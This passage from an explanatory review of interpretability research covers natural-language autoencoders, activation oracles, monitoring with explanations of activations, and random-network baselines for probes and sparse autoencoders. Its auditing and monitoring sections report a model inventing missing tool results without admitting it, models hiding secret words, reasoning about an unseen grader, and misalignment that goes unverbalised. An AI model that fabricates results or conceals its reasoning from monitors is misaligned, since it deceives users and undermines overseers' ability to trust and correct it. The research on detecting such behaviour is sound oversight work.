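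However, a secret word is simple information. Recovering one shows that an NLA can reveal something absent from the text, but gives little evidence that the NLA can accurately explain why a model acted as it did.

### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing designed three tests closer to the questions auditors ask. They trained their own NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The first test was for latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but cannot or will not report. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B about the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text. Some of this advantage may come from the warm start, which used descriptions written by a stronger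 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B when both read the text, so the same questions would be a poor test of Opus 4.8's latent knowledge.

Another test measured whether explanations of a model's activations could reveal if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chose the wrong option, the researchers removed the hint and asked again. A correct answer this time showed that the hint had caused the error, and the same wrong answer showed that it had not. A judge then read an explanation of the activation at the last square and tried to determine whether the hint had caused the error. To succeed, the judge needed the explanation to reveal something about how the model would have answered without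 the hint, which a description of the text could not establish.

In the fabrication test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool. The researchers kept the cases in which it invented the missing information without admitting it. Some explanations described this information as fake or "mock" records, which suggests that the model represented it as invented. On honest transcripts, the judge wrongly reported fabrication about 1% of the time. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

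They then built a new version that read activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of activations from earlier in the text. In a short final stage of training, a judge also rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. The new version did better on most tests, and its statements about the input were substantially more accurate. Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well because the explanations became vague. A sentence about "an academic event or presentation" is less likely to be false than one that names the university, but also less useful.

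Neither these changes nor longer training helped much with misleading hints or bloggers' ages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about either. Their result on hints fits with *Would This Change Your Answer?*, in which NLAs gave agents no advantage over reading the transcript in predicting how prompt changes would affect a model.

Longer training sometimes made the explanations worse for auditing. Every score rose sharply during the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem. This is probably because an explanation has limited space, and training favours the details that most improve reconstruction. The verbaliser in the fruit example would name the shape for the same reason. A developer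 who chose the NLA with the highest FVE could therefore get a less useful auditing tool.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on several kinds of data, including questions whose answers researchers already knew. For example, if a prompt instructs a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, the oracle receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer questions about what the assistant is doing. When applied to a model that was hiding the word "tree" in a guessing game, one oracle revealed both the model's aim and the word.

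An oracle works well when an auditor has a specific question, such as whether the model thinks a user is lying, but an NLA is more useful when the auditor does not know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model believed an English-speaking user was Russian. Asking might also have prompted an oracle to guess "yes".

They trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also gave made-up answers. For example, when asked about a response concerning electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The training procedure was simple and used only one set of questions, so better oracles might make fewer mistakes. Starting from a trained NLA improved the oracles, but first training the model to reproduce the text before an activation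 took less compute and often worked about as well.

Text inversion is a problem for oracles too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. It also identifies flaws in the standard training data and recommends using better conversations and activations from several layers and positions.

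*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method in which one model reconstructs the input text from an activation without seeing a question, and another answers questions from the reconstruction alone. A reader can then check whether a wrong answer came from an error in the reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an activation oracle scored 0.38 on questions about a text's main idea and 0.47 on questions about details. The two-step method scored 0.59 and 0.62, although 28% of its reconstructions were highly repetitive. The method is better than the oracle at recovering what a model read, but it does not show what the model concluded from the text.

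### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic already uses NLAs to examine new models before release. For example, Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Using NLAs to monitor a model continuously is harder because they require a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated about 500 tokens to explain each activation, which makes it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

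One solution is to explain fewer tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations for transcripts that contained hidden instructions, lies or secret words. On three of their four datasets, explaining only the most promising 5% of tokens kept about 96% of the success rate of explaining every token. It usually worked best to choose tokens by the structure of the conversation, such as where a user's message ended and the reply began. This method beat most measurements of the model's internal activity, and choosing tokens this way did not require running the model.

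Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations from neighbouring tokens, so that one explanation covered a longer passage. Signs of fabrication appeared throughout the invented text, so averaging made it easier to detect as long as the averaged passage was no longer than that text. But averaging made secret words harder to detect, because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply. A monitor that used only one passage length could therefore get better at finding one kind of problem but miss another.

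The need for such monitors is growing as models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team's current work includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

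## Concepts found in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested a very large number of small brain regions without correcting for chance matches, so it picked out some whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

Interpretability methods can produce similar results for trained networks and for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Other researchers have found similar results with saliency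 maps, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction. In the case of causal abstraction, Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings to fit algorithms to untrained networks.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate. Researchers infer it from a limited number of inputs, much as a pollster infers a party's support from a limited number of voters. It should therefore come with a margin of error and do better than a stated alternative. Guessing is a weak alternative. A stronger one is that networks with the same design but random weights would give the same result. To test this, researchers apply their method to B such networks and calculate

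p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With only 20 random networks, p is still below 0.05 if none of them does as well.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on BERT, using 100 random networks for comparison. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did reliably better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers reliably beat the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. But comparing the probes only with guessing made the evidence for learning look much stronger than it was.

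### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with several random versions, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the start of the network) and randomised everything else. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that the activations could not consistently indicate any word.

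Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low.

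The table gives scores for two randomly chosen features from each of two layers of the largest model. The last two columns show how widely each feature's activation is spread over tokens, measured by entropy. A value near zero means the feature responds to a single token.

| Network | Label score, layer 0 | Label score, layer 16 | Spread, layer 0 | Spread, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.41, 0.54 |
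| Random, trained embeddings | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.67 | 0.22, 0.11 | 0.00, 0.15 |
| Noise control | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.58, 0.55 |

Two features per layer are too few to compare averages, but they fit the broader pattern. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they mostly still respond to one token or a few. One feature from a random network was labeled as representing adjectives that describe size, but the active word was "small" in all three of the texts that activated it most, so the label presented a detector for one word as a concept.

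Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. But the SAEs did find some features in the trained models that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels. Such features were rare in the random networks, a difference the average score hid.

### Structure that comes from the input

Some of the concepts found in random networks are real, because random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this point. Suppose an input x mixes a few active concepts, so that x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of the concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

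Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

This is a mixture of the same concepts in new directions, so an SAE may still find them. Their experiments with small networks suggest that random layers can also make data look more like a mixture of a few concepts. They leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

Suppose a layer with random weights turns each of the fruit classifier's activations (x, y) into (x + y, x − 2y). The red apple's activation changes from (6, 3) to (9, 0) and the lemon's from (1, 2) to (3, −3). If u and v are the new numbers, a probe that computes (5u + 4v)/3 − 8 gives all four photographs the same roundness scores as before. The probe correctly shows that the new activations encode roundness, but the random layer did not learn to encode it.

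Méloux and colleagues measured how much trained layers add to such inherited structure. They used probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers' contribution is the gap between the scores with trained and random layers, which is much smaller than the probe's full score. Both versions used trained embeddings, so the test does not measure what the embeddings had learned about geography.

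A concept that can be detected in an untrained network can still matter for misaligned reasoning. For example, a probe could probably detect a fruit's colour in an untrained classifier, because the colour is present in the pixels. If colour matches the trained classifier's representations no better than the untrained one's, researchers cannot attribute the match to training, but the trained classifier may still use colour.

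### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also learn a task itself, by memorising which answer goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech from a list of 45 and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is

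selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a probe detects a concept with 90% accuracy. If it also reaches 85% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 90% is weak evidence that the network represents the concept, because the probe could learn almost any labelling. If it reaches 55% on random labels, the 90% is much stronger evidence.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

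| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can memorise. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs 31.4).

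*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests had suggested that the method was unusually selective. Activations that make each word easy to identify also make random word labels easier to learn. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may explain their result on ELMo's first layer.

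A control task works best when it matches the shortcut a probe could take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from earlier steps help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored higher than the control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

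Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the concept. An untrained network's activations might encode it too, so researchers still need to compare a selective probe's results with those from random networks before they can say that the model learned the concept.

### Matches by chance

The problem in the salmon study arises whenever researchers test many concepts. Suppose they check a network for 1,000 concepts, using a test that gives a false positive 1% of the time. If the network encodes none of the concepts, they should still expect ten matches, and if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. If the network encodes 40 of the concepts and the test detects 32 of these, the other 960 will add about ten false matches, so nearly a quarter of the reported matches will be wrong.

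Searching through SAE features multiplies the number of tests again. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 737 of these features would match any given concept by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 concepts, a threshold of 0.01 becomes 0.00001. This is hard to combine with random networks, because the formula above needs at least 99,999 of them to give a p-value that low. An option that needs fewer random networks is to record the highest score that any concept gets in each one, and accept only matches in the real network that score higher than nearly all of these. Gröger and colleagues used a similar method to correct for choosing the best-matching layers.

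Researchers can instead accept some false matches but limit their share, known as the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this by comparing each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that relates to the other features in the same way but adds no information about the labels. The paper argues that this method lets researchers report that at most 10% of its 129 discoveries are false. This slightly overstates the guarantee, which limits the average share over many repetitions, so any single list could contain more than 13 false matches.

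Retesting the matches on held-out data, which was not used to find them, also helps remove those that arose by chance. If ten chance matches face the same 1% test on new inputs, only 0.1 should pass on average. But retesting will not remove a match that depends on a real correlation with something else. A feature that detects forests will still match "deer" in new photographs if most of the deer in them are among trees.

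### Choosing the baseline

*PhysSAE* (2026), which looks for physical concepts in networks that solve equations, found that shuffling a concept's values across positions gave a baseline that was too easy to beat. Every concept scored well above its shuffled version, because the real values vary smoothly from place to place and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Untrained networks also compute many smooth functions, so this result was not evidence of learning. The study instead compares each network with five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations, and requires a score above the 95th percentile of this group.

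*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models of gene activity against increasingly strict baselines. Genes that are active together tend to have similar representations, whether or not one regulates the other. So in a stricter test, the researchers shuffled the regulation labels only among gene pairs with similar levels of joint activity. Many results that had looked convincing against weaker baselines disappeared.

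Klotz and colleagues built a random baseline into their 2026 benchmark for matching SAE features to human labels. They subtract the score of an SAE with random weights and the same number of features, because larger SAEs get higher scores by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues used a baseline that is only partly random. They trained SAEs on ordinary language models but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Labels fitted these features almost as well as those of a fully trained SAE (0.88 compared with 0.90), and the features worked about as well for editing facts in the model. However, this baseline leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept direction perpendicular to that starting point.

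Holding the directions completely fixed made a bigger difference. In one SAE design, the explained variance fell from 85% to 58%. In another, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to 0.6, although at one setting the best single feature for a concept detected it just as accurately. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Good reconstruction was also a poor guide to feature recovery when they tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

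### Testing the effect on the output

A match can pass a random baseline and still have the wrong interpretation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this with SAEs on two Pythia models. The researchers used separate parts of their data to train the SAEs, label features and test the labels. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 of their constructed meaningless features, such as random directions.

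For each SAE, they took the 150 features whose labelled tokens were most overrepresented. They removed each feature's contribution from the activations and checked whether the model's predictions worsened more for the labelled token than for other tokens. This happened for 45% of the features they could compare, but only 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half lacked support from the intervention. Some of these may still be correct, because other parts of the network can compensate for a missing feature.

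Méloux and colleagues use a tiny network to show how competing explanations can fit the same network. Two neurons, A and B, copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Deleting either neuron leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to produce it. One researcher could therefore explain the network by A alone and another by B alone. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if the output depended only on B. The same test on B rules out the explanation based on A. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.
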